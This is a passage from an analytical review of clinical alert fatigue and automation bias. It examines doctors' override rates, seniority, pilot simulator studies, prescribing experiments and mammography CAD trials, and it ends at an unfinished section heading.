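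The team found less support for desensitisation. They followed six new reminders, and responses peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

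Their result and the falling dwell times at Duke and in Singapore could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Clinicians might spend less time on an alert each month because they are learning to recognise it, in which case they would accept it just as often, or because they have stopped taking it in, in which case they should accept it less. Wang and colleagues recorded both response times and dismissals for the new catheter alert, and found that physicians with a stronger record of dismissing it were also more likely to dismiss the next one within 3 seconds. This gives some support to the second explanation, but dismissed alerts came back, so physicians may only have been putting them off.

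Acceptance of drug alerts could hardly fall further, since the median clinician accepted none in the whole period. Physicians accepted 0.2% and nurse practitioners 0.9%, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and how often alerts repeated. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may accept more because they have less training in pharmacology. If so, the clinicians who knew more about drugs dismissed more drug warnings. Whether they were inattentive or using good judgement would depend on whether the warnings were right for those patients.

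### Telling recognition from reflex

Interviews give some idea of what happens in those two seconds. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospital sites between August 2024 and March 2025. Many said that they recognised alerts quickly from titles, colours or layout, or knew which one was coming before it appeared, and that they often did not feel fatigued by these alerts. Some alerts were useful reminders even though the doctors closed them quickly. Other doctors described closing alerts in a way that was closer to reflex. One compared the work to whack-a-mole, and another had become "so used to clicking boxes".

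A third doctor described both, reading an alert the first time but by the next day remembering only that it was not relevant, and not which drugs it mentioned. This shows a weakness in the reply that experts simply recognise familiar alerts. A doctor can recognise the kind of alert at a glance, which is enough if the message is the same every time, as with the catheter reminder, but not if the important part is a number or a drug name that changes from patient to patient. The resident at UCSF could have recognised another dosing alert in two seconds and still missed that this one concerned 38.5 tablets.

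Recognition works better when the doctor already knows the relevant fact about the patient. *Effects of a computerized feedback intervention on safety performance by junior doctors* reports an interview with a British doctor who said they would ignore a prompt to assess the risk of blood clots if the patient was already on enoxaparin, which prevents clots, but would not ignore a red warning score. Dismissing the prompt for that reason takes about a second and involves medical knowledge.

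Many of the junior participants in Newton and colleagues' study believed that senior clinicians suffered more from alert fatigue. But the more experienced participants said they suffered less than they used to, because they were more confident and needed less effort to respond properly. One recalled often clicking "advice ignored" as a newer doctor without really understanding the reason. If that is typical, an intern may close an alert quickly without understanding it, and a few years later close a similar one just as quickly because they know enough to judge it. This evidence is weak, because the participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour, none was a senior specialist, and people who have become faster at something may easily believe they have also become better at it.

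Some doctors said they stopped dismissing alerts so quickly for a while after making an error or moving to a new role, but the habit returned. Recognition alone is unlikely to explain the habit, since a doctor whose quick dismissals were all well judged would have had little to correct.

A doctor who closes a long and unfamiliar message in one second has not read it. If her dwell time falls over repeated encounters, something about her response has changed. A long dwell time is harder to interpret because she may be reading, typing or answering a colleague. For this reason, Elias and colleagues dropped any alert that stayed open for more than ten minutes. Researchers could learn more by occasionally placing an unusual and serious warning inside a familiar-looking alert. Doctors should slow down for it if they take in the content, but not if they are acting on reflex. Comparing junior and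 senior doctors on such a test would show whether experience helps them take in an alert at a glance or only makes them close it sooner.

Without such a test, researchers often infer fatigue from overrides and response times. Ray and Wilson (2026), introducing a review of earlier systematic reviews, describe the criteria for deciding whether alert fatigue is present as poorly defined. They define it as dismissing alerts because they are excessive or irrelevant, but response times and override counts can't show why a doctor dismissed an alert. Newton and colleagues recommend asking clinicians as well as timing them, which would help to distinguish doctors who feel worn down from those who are merely quick. Neither measure can establish whether the order a doctor let through was safe for the patient.

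## Whether overrides are right, and whether senior doctors override less

Researchers have checked thousands of overrides against patients' charts, and much of what they found supports the view that doctors use their expertise to filter alerts. Many of the alerts they dismissed were irrelevant to the patient.

In 2016 and 2017, for example, the software in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston repeatedly warned doctors about allergies to the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). Researchers examined 99 of these warnings that doctors had overridden. Only 10 concerned a recorded allergy to acetaminophen alone. The rest came from a recorded allergy to a combined product, such as acetaminophen with the opioid oxycodone, where the other ingredient may well have caused the reaction. The same software warned against giving two blood thinners together when the doctor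 was replacing one with the other. Anyone who knew the treatment plan could quickly and correctly dismiss that warning.

### How reviewers judge an override

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of overrides and describes how such studies usually judge whether an override was appropriate. A group of doctors, pharmacists and nurses agrees on criteria for each kind of alert, using guidelines and their own experience. Reviewers then apply the criteria to the patient's chart and the doctor's stated reason. Overriding an allergy warning might count as appropriate if the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, and overriding a dose warning might count if the doctor said they would monitor the patient. Reviewers within a study generally agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that the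 criteria were sound, since reviewers who shared a lenient criterion would also agree.

Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all types of alert, about 60% of overrides were appropriate, but the share ranged from 98% for duplicate drugs and 96.5% for allergies to 26.4% for suggestions based on the patient's age and 2.2% for those based on kidney function. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarises a study of 157,483 alerts that showed a similar pattern outside hospital wards. In that study, 53% of overrides were appropriate, ranging from 12% for kidney recommendations to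 92% for allergies.

Across the 23 studies, override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of appropriate overrides from 29.4% to 100%. These ranges are little evidence of how doctors differ, because the studies counted different things. The 46.2% comes from a hospital study for which Nanji and colleagues give 73.3%. The two figures probably differ because the lower one includes more kinds of alert. The 29.4% comes from a study of kidney dosing alerts alone, and the 100% from allergy alerts in outpatients.

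In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied overrides of drug-interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already spent years removing less useful alerts. Clinicians could not override alerts for the most dangerous combinations, so the team looked at the next level down, combinations likely to cause serious injury. They randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode the largest share of these alerts. Of these 496 overrides, they judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate. The others included combinations that can cause a dangerous heart rhythm or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

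To override one of these alerts, the clinician had to choose a reason from a menu, and the most common choice was "will monitor as recommended". Slight and colleagues checked the charts for the 121 appropriate overrides with this reason and found the monitoring in only 43. Some tests may have taken place outside the hospital group, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Counting every kind of stated intention, clinicians followed through on 214 of the 338. So only 43% of the original 496 overrides were both acceptable on the first screening and followed up. It is generous to call an override appropriate if it was safe only with monitoring that never happened.

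The overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate do seem to have been riskier for patients, and not just technical breaches of a guideline. In the Boston intensive care units, reviewers judged 81.6% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Among patients who then received the drug, there were 2.7 possible or definite drug injuries per 100 appropriate overrides and 16.5 per 100 inappropriate ones. The reviewers who looked for injuries did not know which overrides their colleagues had judged inappropriate. However, all but four of the 56 injuries could have had another cause, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

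### What a doctor who reads nothing would score

Suppose that 5 of every 100 alerts warn of a dangerous order. If a doctor dismisses all 100 unread, reviewers would judge 95% of her overrides appropriate. If a colleague reads all 100, acts on four of the five that matter and dismisses the other 96, reviewers would judge 95 of those 96 overrides appropriate, or 99%. Their scores differ by four points, but the first doctor missed five dangerous orders and the second missed one.

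So a high share of appropriate overrides does not show that anyone read the alerts. If a doctor overrides every alert, the share of appropriate overrides equals the share of alerts that were useless, so it measures the quality of the software's alerts.

Between May 2017 and April 2018, clinicians in one set of hospital records overrode all 37,100 alerts recommending a different dose because of poor kidney function, and all 5,095 alerts recommending that they avoid a drug for the same reason. Reviewers judged the override appropriate for 90.5% of a sample of the dose alerts and 76.5% of a sample of the alerts to avoid a drug. Clinicians had overridden every alert of both kinds, so the difference arose because more of the alerts to avoid a drug were relevant (29.6% compared with 12.5%).

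The share of overrides judged appropriate can rise because the alerts have got worse. Poly and colleagues list two studies of intensive care at Brigham and Women's Hospital, in which the share of appropriate overrides of kidney alerts was 27% in 2009–2011 and 87.5% in 2016–2017. The rise probably reflects a change in software more than a change in the doctors' judgement. Between the studies, the hospital replaced its own carefully tailored software with a commercial system that added many insignificant kidney alerts about potassium and magnesium.

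A better test of expert filtering is whether doctors override useless alerts more often than useful ones. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) make this test possible in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, because they judged both the alerts and the responses. They reviewed 382 alerts from the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, covering 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. Only 28 of the alerts were relevant to the patient. The doctors responded appropriately to 353 alerts, or 92.4%. However, a doctor who ignored every alert would have been right about the 354 irrelevant ones and scored 92.7%.

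The doctors overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts (96%) but only 15 of the 28 relevant ones (54%). Doctors should produce a gap like this if they use their expertise to filter alerts, but not if they dismiss alerts by reflex. They still went ahead with more than half of the orders that the software had rightly questioned. In eight cases they made the opposite mistake, a commission error, by following an irrelevant alert when they should not have.

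The gap may be smaller than it looks. Park and colleagues counted an alert as relevant only if it suited the patient's condition and had helped the doctor with the order, so an alert that the doctor followed was more likely to count as relevant. Their reviewers also often disagreed about the doctors' responses, with an agreement score of 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, the study is some evidence that doctors take in more of these alerts than their override rate suggests.

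### Whether senior doctors override less

The clearest evidence that senior doctors override less comes from the same emergency department. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, analysed 102,887 alerts over 18 months. Residents overrode 64.2% of their alerts, fellows (who have finished residency and are training further) 61.1%, and faculty, the most senior group, 55.9%. After adjustment for specialty, the severity of the patient's condition, and the type of alert and drug, the odds that faculty would override an alert were still 27% lower than for residents. Yoo and colleagues note that this contradicts the common expectation that experienced doctors override more because they already know the information in the alert.

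A hospital in Baltimore had a similar gap, though its clinicians overrode far more warnings. *Factors associated with medication warning acceptance for hospitalized adults* (2015) covers 40,391 orders at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center that each triggered a single warning. Clinicians cancelled only 4% of these orders. Residents cancelled 3.1% of theirs and attending physicians 6.8%. But hospitalists, who are also fully trained doctors and specialise in inpatient care, cancelled 3.1%, the same as residents.

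*The Effect of Provider Characteristics on the Responses to Medication-Related Decision Support* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2015) compared 299 staff physicians with 123 house staff, who are doctors still in training, at primary care practices in the same Boston hospital group that Slight and colleagues studied. Staff physicians overrode slightly more of the alerts they saw, 49% against 45% for house staff. The oldest physicians, those aged about 59 and over, overrode the most, at 57%. The share of alerts overridden is a better measure of how doctors respond to alerts than the number of overrides per prescription, which also depends on how many alerts the prescriptions set off. House staff made more overrides per 100 prescriptions, 0.70 against 0.39, which can happen if their prescriptions set off more alerts.

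Cho and colleagues also report that house staff overrode more after adjusting for other characteristics. Their model estimates this difference separately for each age group, and the main figure they report, 1.10 overrides per 100 prescriptions, applies only to the oldest group. There can't have been many house staff that old. The difference is 0.09 for those under 33 and slightly negative for the ages in between.

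Cho and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that graduates of the five top-ranked US medical schools made 0.60 overrides per 100 prescriptions, compared with 0.42 for other physicians. They suggest that these schools may teach prescribing badly or that their graduates may be overconfident. But the two groups overrode almost the same share of their alerts, 47% and 48%, and the difference after adjustment was too small to show that better-trained doctors pay less attention to alerts.

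*Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) found no significant difference in override rates between attending physicians and residents in a large US teaching hospital system. The 461 physicians overrode 93% of the 2,455 alerts they saw in four days. Only 175 alerts were not overridden, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction.

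Among residents, the more experienced ones overrode more alerts. Researchers compared 126 internal medicine residents at two US hospital systems, UPMC Pinnacle and MetroHealth, by year of training, using 52,624 alerts from three months in the winter of 2018–2019. First-year residents overrode 88.4%, second-years 89.5% and third-years 91.1%. Most of this trend came from UPMC Pinnacle, where the rate rose from 81% in the first year to 90% in the third. At MetroHealth it rose by only about one point, all between the first and second years. The residents were in the same programmes and did broadly similar work, which makes them easier to compare than a resident and a professor. But the researchers compared different residents at one time rather than following the same people through their training.

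### Workload, prescribing and who types the order

The results conflict partly because doctors of different ranks also differ in other ways, such as how many alerts they receive. The rough averages below are the number of alerts divided by the number of doctors in each group, over 18 months in Seoul and seven months in Baltimore.

| | Alerts per doctor | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, residents | 261 | 64.2% |
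| Seoul, fellows | 53 | 61.1% |
| Seoul, faculty | 17 | 55.9% |
| Baltimore, hospitalists | 163 | 96.9% |
| Baltimore, residents | 91 | 96.9% |
| Baltimore, fellows | 34 | 96.3% |
| Baltimore, attending physicians | 33 | 93.2% |

Faculty members in the Seoul emergency department each saw about one alert a month, so they may have considered it more carefully because it was unusual, whatever their rank. The Baltimore hospitalists help test this explanation because they were senior but saw the most warnings of any group. They overrode warnings as often as the residents did. After adjustment, they were slightly more likely than residents to accept a warning, but the difference was much smaller than that between attending physicians and residents.

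Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, studied all departments of the Seoul hospital after it introduced new software. The override rate began to rise after about a year, and rose more among trainees and fellows than among faculty. Doctors who received more alerts also had larger increases. The difference by rank remained after adjusting for the number of alerts, so workload may not fully explain it.

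Workload doesn't explain the other studies well either. Bryant and colleagues found no significant link between how many alerts a physician saw and how many she overrode. The third-year residents in the two US programmes overrode the most but saw the fewest alerts, about 102 a month compared with 138 for first-years. The alerts they had seen in earlier years may have made them less responsive, and they may also have known more.

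Knowing more should raise a doctor's override rate, because better prescribers make fewer mistakes for the software to catch. For example, if 10% of a novice's alerts pointed to a real error but only 2% of an expert's did, a novice who responded perfectly would override 90% of alerts and an expert 98%. The expert's higher rate would then reflect better prescribing rather than less attention. A low override rate among seniors is equally hard to interpret, since they might be reading alerts more carefully or making more errors that need correcting.

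Senior doctors also prescribe different drugs from junior doctors, and to different patients. In Baltimore, clinicians accepted 7.0% of warnings about drugs that rarely triggered them, but only 1.9% of warnings about the seven drugs that triggered the most. They accepted 2.4% of warnings about high-risk drugs and 4.5% of warnings about other drugs. *Factors associated with medication warning acceptance for hospitalized adults* calls it disturbing that young doctors so often ignored warnings about dangerous drugs, but adds that many of them were probably low-quality warnings. The comparison between ranks adjusted for the drug's risk and how often it triggered warnings, but not for whether the warnings were valid.

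The override logs also may not show who made the decision. In the Seoul emergency department, residents received 90% of the alerts. Some were presumably entering orders that a senior doctor had decided on, as happened on the Sydney ward rounds. A resident may override a warning because she doesn't feel able to change her superior's order, and the override is logged as hers. A faculty member entering her own order is free to change it, so the gap in override rates between residents and faculty could reflect authority as much as attention. In Baltimore, medical students could also enter orders, which a licensed clinician then had to sign. But the software did not repeat the warning at signing, so the more expert clinician never saw it.

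The logs may also miscount overrides. Yoo and colleagues counted an override when the doctor completed the order without making the change the alert recommended. Park and colleagues later read the charts at the same hospital and found that many doctors had dropped an order after an alert, then prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. Of the 182 alerts in their sample that the log listed as not overridden, at least 155 were overrides. They had deliberately chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the error in the earlier study was probably smaller. But it could still affect that study's comparison of residents and faculty, who differed by only about eight points. For example, if a professor cancelled an order and a resident re-entered it an hour later, the log would record that the professor had heeded the alert.

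### Whether senior doctors override better

Researchers need to judge overrides and record who made them, as Slight and colleagues did, because even a perfect count by rank would not show who was right. Among the heavy overriders in their sample, reviewers judged 42% of staff physicians' overrides inappropriate (105 of 248), compared with 30% of residents' (17 of 56) and 18% of nurses' (13 of 72). The nurses' lower figure fits with Ancker's finding that nurse practitioners accept more drug alerts than physicians do. However, the differences between the groups could be due to chance, because they were not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for each clinician contributing eight overrides.

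The groups differed more clearly in follow-up. When an override was appropriate, staff physicians did what they had said they would do in 67 of 143 cases (47%), residents in 21 of 39 (54%) and nurses in 49 of 59 (83%). A senior physician may have delegated the blood test to someone who forgot it, or chosen "will monitor" because it was the quickest way past the alert. Slight and colleagues suspect that some clinicians picked reasons at random.

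The sample included only seven residents, and all the clinicians were included because they overrode alerts unusually often, so they may not be typical of their rank. Male clinicians made inappropriate overrides nearly twice as often as female clinicians (44% compared with 24%), possibly in part because male doctors see more male patients and prescribe more sildenafil, which is dangerous with several common drugs. Differences in prescribing could also help explain the difference between staff physicians and residents. But most of the alerts were well chosen and concerned serious interactions, where greater knowledge of drugs ought to have helped, and the senior physicians' overrides were still no better than the residents'.

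## Pilots and prescribers faced with wrong or missing alerts

Hospital logs record the warnings that doctors dismiss but not the warnings that should have appeared and didn't. So researchers usually have to stage failures to learn how people respond when software is wrong or fails to warn them. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began doing this in the 1990s with pilots and students in flight simulators. Medical researchers later adopted their term "automation bias" and their division of the resulting errors into omission and commission.

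### A false fire warning in the cockpit

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpits", in which screens have replaced most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes one of the failures pilots faced in the team's research. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and the system that reports engine faults gave a false fire warning. Although the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire, virtually all of them shut down an engine.

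On a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. So by their own judgment, shutting down a healthy engine was not a sensible precaution, even though ignoring a real fire could be far worse. They knew the right rule and didn't apply it, much like the UCSF pharmacist who had named the correct dose of Septra and then approved 38.5 tablets.

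The mistake was so common that flight experience can't have made much difference. If 19 pilots in 20 shut down the engine and half of the 20 were veterans, at least nine of the ten veterans did so. But this applies only to a loud and alarming message. Experience might still have made a difference with a subtler failure that misled half the pilots.

Mosier and colleagues found that making some pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but that pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis of the results, and careful pilots may simply be the kind who feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there, so a pilot who sincerely reports having checked may be wrong.

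Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, gives a reason why experience might help less than expected in an automated cockpit. A novice works out when to start descending partly by calculation, while an experienced pilot may look out of the window and see that the moment is right. In an automated aircraft, however, most of the information is on screens, and the pilot has to check deliberately, step by step, that the displays agree with each other and with what the aircraft should be doing. Long practice at recognising situations at a glance does not necessarily make a pilot better at this checking.

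One of Mosier's examples is an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but they had the flight controls in another mode, in which "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The resident at UCSF made much the same mistake when she entered the right number in the wrong dosing unit.

This argument is theoretical and applies to some kinds of medical work better than others. A doctor checking whether an order, a record and an alert agree is in a similar position to the pilot, but a dermatologist with an AI's opinion on a mole can still look at the mole.

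### Whether people would have missed the problem anyway

Someone who misses a problem when the automation is silent might also have missed it without automation. Finding out requires a comparison group. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. For half of them, an automated aid announced when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

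The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41% of these six, while students without it missed only 3% of them. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 65% of the time.

The aid still made the students more accurate overall. Across all events, they responded correctly about 89% of the time, compared with about 84% for students working alone. When the aid was right, the figures were 94% and 82%. The students with the aid did worse only on the few events where it failed.

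The students estimated that the aid was about 81% reliable, when it was actually 94% reliable, so blind trust doesn't explain their errors well. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. A person can therefore know that a system is fallible and still rely on it to do the checking.

### Experts and novices both err, but perhaps not equally

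In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. They based this largely on the experiments by Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues. They also concluded that experts show complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it usually works, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

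Those experiments are good evidence that professionals make these errors, but not that they make as many as novices would. We can't compare the pilots' near-universal mistake with the students' 65%, because the students tracked a target with a joystick and the pilots flew a realistic simulator. If wrong advice lowered experts' accuracy by 10 points and novices' by 40, both groups would be susceptible, but expertise would still give a great deal of protection.

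The claim about training is also stronger than the evidence. In a second experiment, Skitka and her colleagues tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Working in pairs made no difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every prompt or telling students that they must check each one. But students who were taught beforehand about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six false prompts, compared with 3.84 for students with the usual training. This usefully cut commission errors by about a third, but the students still obeyed 43% of the false prompts and missed as many of the unannounced events as the others.

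This was also a short briefing for people new to the task. Years of practice, in which a doctor sees what happens to patients after good and bad decisions, might have a larger or smaller effect than a briefing. To find out, researchers would have to give junior and senior people the same wrong alerts.

### False and missing alerts in electronic prescribing

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) was the first study to test for automation bias with the kind of alert that hospital doctors see routinely. The participants were 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees at Australian universities, with an average age of 24. Each student used a simulated prescribing system to enter the drugs listed for nine fictional patients. Every list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. An independent pharmacist rated one of the nine errors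 as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

For three of the patients, the system had no alerts, and the researchers told the students so. For another three, it correctly warned about the dangerous drug. For the remaining three, it failed to warn about the dangerous drug and falsely warned about a safe one. After any alert, the student could remove the drug or override the alert and give a reason. Students could open a standard drug reference from the alert or from the ordering screens.

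The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, so they should always check the reference and trust it over an alert. In fact, about half of the alerts each student saw were false.

| | Missed the dangerous drug | Left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

*Share of scenarios in which students made each error, from Lyell and colleagues.*

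Correct alerts reduced missed errors by 41 percentage points. When the system failed to flag the dangerous drug, students missed it (an omission error) 29 points more often than when they had no alerts at all. With false alerts, the share of scenarios in which students withheld a drug the patient needed (a commission error) rose by 57 points. Lyell and colleagues also report that, in relative terms, prescribing errors of all kinds fell by 58.8% with correct alerts and rose by 86.6% with wrong ones. The second figure is somewhat too high because the analysis included 356 scenarios with wrong alerts but only 324 with none.

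The missing alerts may not be the only cause of the increase in missed errors, because every scenario with a missing alert also included a false one. A student who had dealt with the false alert may have thought she had found the problem and stopped looking, especially if she had noticed that each patient's list seemed to contain one error. The experiment did not include scenarios in which the system missed the dangerous drug and gave no other alerts, which is the more common situation in a hospital.

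The students overrode correct alerts in only 8.3% of scenarios, whereas hospital doctors override most of the drug alerts they see. This is probably because the students hadn't spent years dismissing useless alerts. They had just heard that the system was accurate, and they saw about six alerts in total. If a hospital replaced its frequent, often useless alerts with a few accurate ones, its doctors might behave more like these students, both when the alerts were right and when they were wrong. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which more accurate automation increased automation bias.

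Even so, a doctor who relies on a good alert system without checking it could do better than one who has no system. At the error rates in the table, the system would reduce missed dangerous drugs unless it failed in more than about six scenarios in ten. If withholding a needed drug counts as much as missing a dangerous one, the system would help only if it failed in fewer than about one in three. These thresholds would be different in practice, because most real prescriptions contain no serious errors.

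Lyell and colleagues expected students to make more errors when they were interrupted or had more information to sort through, but neither made a difference. The harder scenarios listed eight drugs instead of three. Without alerts, the students did about equally badly on both kinds, so the harder ones may not have been hard enough to test whether more information leads to more errors.

The experiment shows that wrong alerts can cause errors, but it cannot test whether seniority protects against those errors, because every participant was a student. Most rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and without alerts they missed about half of the dangerous drugs. Lyell and colleagues expect the effect to vary with experience and familiarity with the drugs.

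### Estimates from other medical studies

Qualified doctors make these errors too. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014) asked general practitioners what they would prescribe in a series of clinical scenarios. Some changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after software gave them wrong advice.

In an earlier systematic review (2012), the same team proposed using such reversals to measure automation bias. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, report that the studies in that review found rates of 6% to 11% across several medical fields. In their own experiment, they found a rate of about 7% when 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, though other experiments test the effect of doctors' experience more directly.

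A reversal is convincing evidence that the advice did harm, because the doctor had already given the right answer. But counting reversals misses omission errors, and it misses cases where a doctor would have been right but never formed a view because the advice came first. Where researchers count reversals as a share of all decisions, a low rate may mean only that the software was seldom wrong.

Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. If this is a relative increase, doctors who would have made 20 mistakes in 100 cases would make about 25. The prescribing students did much worse. Wrong alerts raised their missed errors by 58% in relative terms and made them about nine times as likely to withhold a safe drug. Their inexperience may partly explain this, but so may the study's design, which gave them two failures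 at once. The tasks differ too much to show how much of the gap is due to experience.

### Looking without seeing

Checking alerts seems to help. Lyell and colleagues cite research on industrial process control which found that people who looked at less of the relevant information made more commission errors. In their own experiment, students who rightly overrode a false alert often mentioned that the drug reference didn't list the interaction.

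But they also cite experiments by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch in which some participants opened all the information they needed to see that the automation was wrong and followed it anyway. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". A prescriber might do the same by opening a drug's reference page, skimming the list of interactions, and removing the drug even though the interaction in the alert isn't listed.

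This is a problem for the idea that knowledge protects doctors, which assumes that an expert who sees the evidence will notice that it conflicts with the advice. A doctor may look at the evidence without taking it in, perhaps because she opened the page expecting it to confirm the alert, or she may take it in but give it too little weight. Skitka draws a related distinction between people who act before looking at other sources and people who notice those sources but discount them in favour of the automation.

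Expertise might help in different ways in each case. A pharmacologist who knows the drug well may notice a contradiction that a student would miss, but only if she is paying some attention to the page. If she instead gives the evidence too little weight, confidence in her own judgement should matter more than knowledge. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine already knew how to diagnose a fire, so knowing more about that would not have helped them.

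For the same reason, counting how often doctors open the reference page is a poor measure of protection. Asking them whether they checked is also unreliable, since pilots remembered cues that had never appeared. A better test would be to ask participants, immediately after they accept a wrong alert, what the reference page said about the drug. Correct answers would distinguish participants who saw the evidence and discounted it from those who probably never took it in.

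## Mammogram readers misled by computer prompts

A prescriber who suspects a false alert has to look the drug up, but a doctor reading a mammogram already has the evidence in front of her, whether or not the software has marked it. Reading mammograms is also a narrow skill that researchers can measure directly by comparing a reader's decisions with what later happened to the women. If task expertise protects anyone from automation bias, it should protect experienced mammogram readers.

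In breast screening, a reader examines each woman's mammogram and decides whether to recall her for further tests. The reader's sensitivity is the share of women with cancer who are recalled, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who are not.

### When the software leaves a cancer unmarked

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software scans a digitised mammogram and marks areas that may be abnormal. The reader should examine the films first and then look at the marks, so in theory a missing mark should not cause her to miss a cancer. One system, R2 ImageChecker, marked about 90% of cancers in an early evaluation, but it also placed an average of two marks on every case. Since most women who attend screening are healthy, most of those marks were false alarms. A reader soon learns that a mark means little. A mammogram with no marks is less common, and she may take it as good evidence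 that the woman is healthy.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested how mammogram readers respond when the software's output is wrong. An earlier British trial of the same software had found no effect on readers' average performance, but its films included few cancers that the software had missed. The team therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had correctly marked 10 of the cancers, marked only the wrong areas on 11, and left 9 unmarked.

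Twenty readers from three British screening centres read these films with the software's marks and recalled only 52% of the cancers. This was so low that the researchers wondered whether the films were too hard. They recruited 19 other readers to read the same films without the software, who recalled 68%.

| Cancers | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
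| Correctly marked | 81% | 90% | 9 |
| Marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% | 13 |
| Unmarked | 21% | 46% | 25 |

The gap was widest for the unmarked cancers, as expected if readers took a missing mark as reassurance. At least 18 of the 20 readers with CAD missed seven of these nine cancers.

But readers with CAD also did 9 points worse on cancers that the software had marked correctly, where it should have helped them. They recalled fewer healthy women too (10% compared with 14%). The 9-point difference was not statistically significant, but both findings suggest that the CAD group may have been less inclined to recall women in general. The researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. If differences between the groups explained 9 points of every gap, the missing marks would still account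 for about 16 points on the unmarked cancers. The CAD group wasn't obviously less qualified, since 12 of its 20 members were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 in the other group.

The team also asked six of the most senior readers to re-examine the cancers, knowing where each one was. Their answers suggested that six of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to see on the films. Excluding those six cancers, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

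Another CAD study, described in Patient Care, found a similar but smaller effect. For cancers that developed within a year and that the software left unmarked, doctors' sensitivity fell from 37.4% without CAD to 30.1% with it. Sensitivity barely changed for the cancers the software marked.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways in which a missing mark could lead a reader to miss a cancer. She may stop searching too early and never see it. Or she may see a faint shadow, be unsure about it, and decide that it is harmless because the software did not mark it. She is then using the software to judge abnormalities, though its designers intended it only to help find them. Expertise seems more likely to help in the second case, because an expert may be sure enough about the shadow not to need reassurance, whereas in the first case she doesn't look at that part of the breast and so can't apply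 her knowledge.

These readers had reason to rely on the absence of marks. All 20 had taken part in the earlier trial, where only one or two of the unmarked cases in each set of 60 were cancers. In the new set, nine unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had told the readers that the software would miss so many more. Of the ten who completed a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five had found the marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones. The experiment shows how readers respond when a tool they have good reason to trust gets worse without their knowledge, but not how often this happens in ordinary screening.

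### The most skilled readers on the hardest cancers

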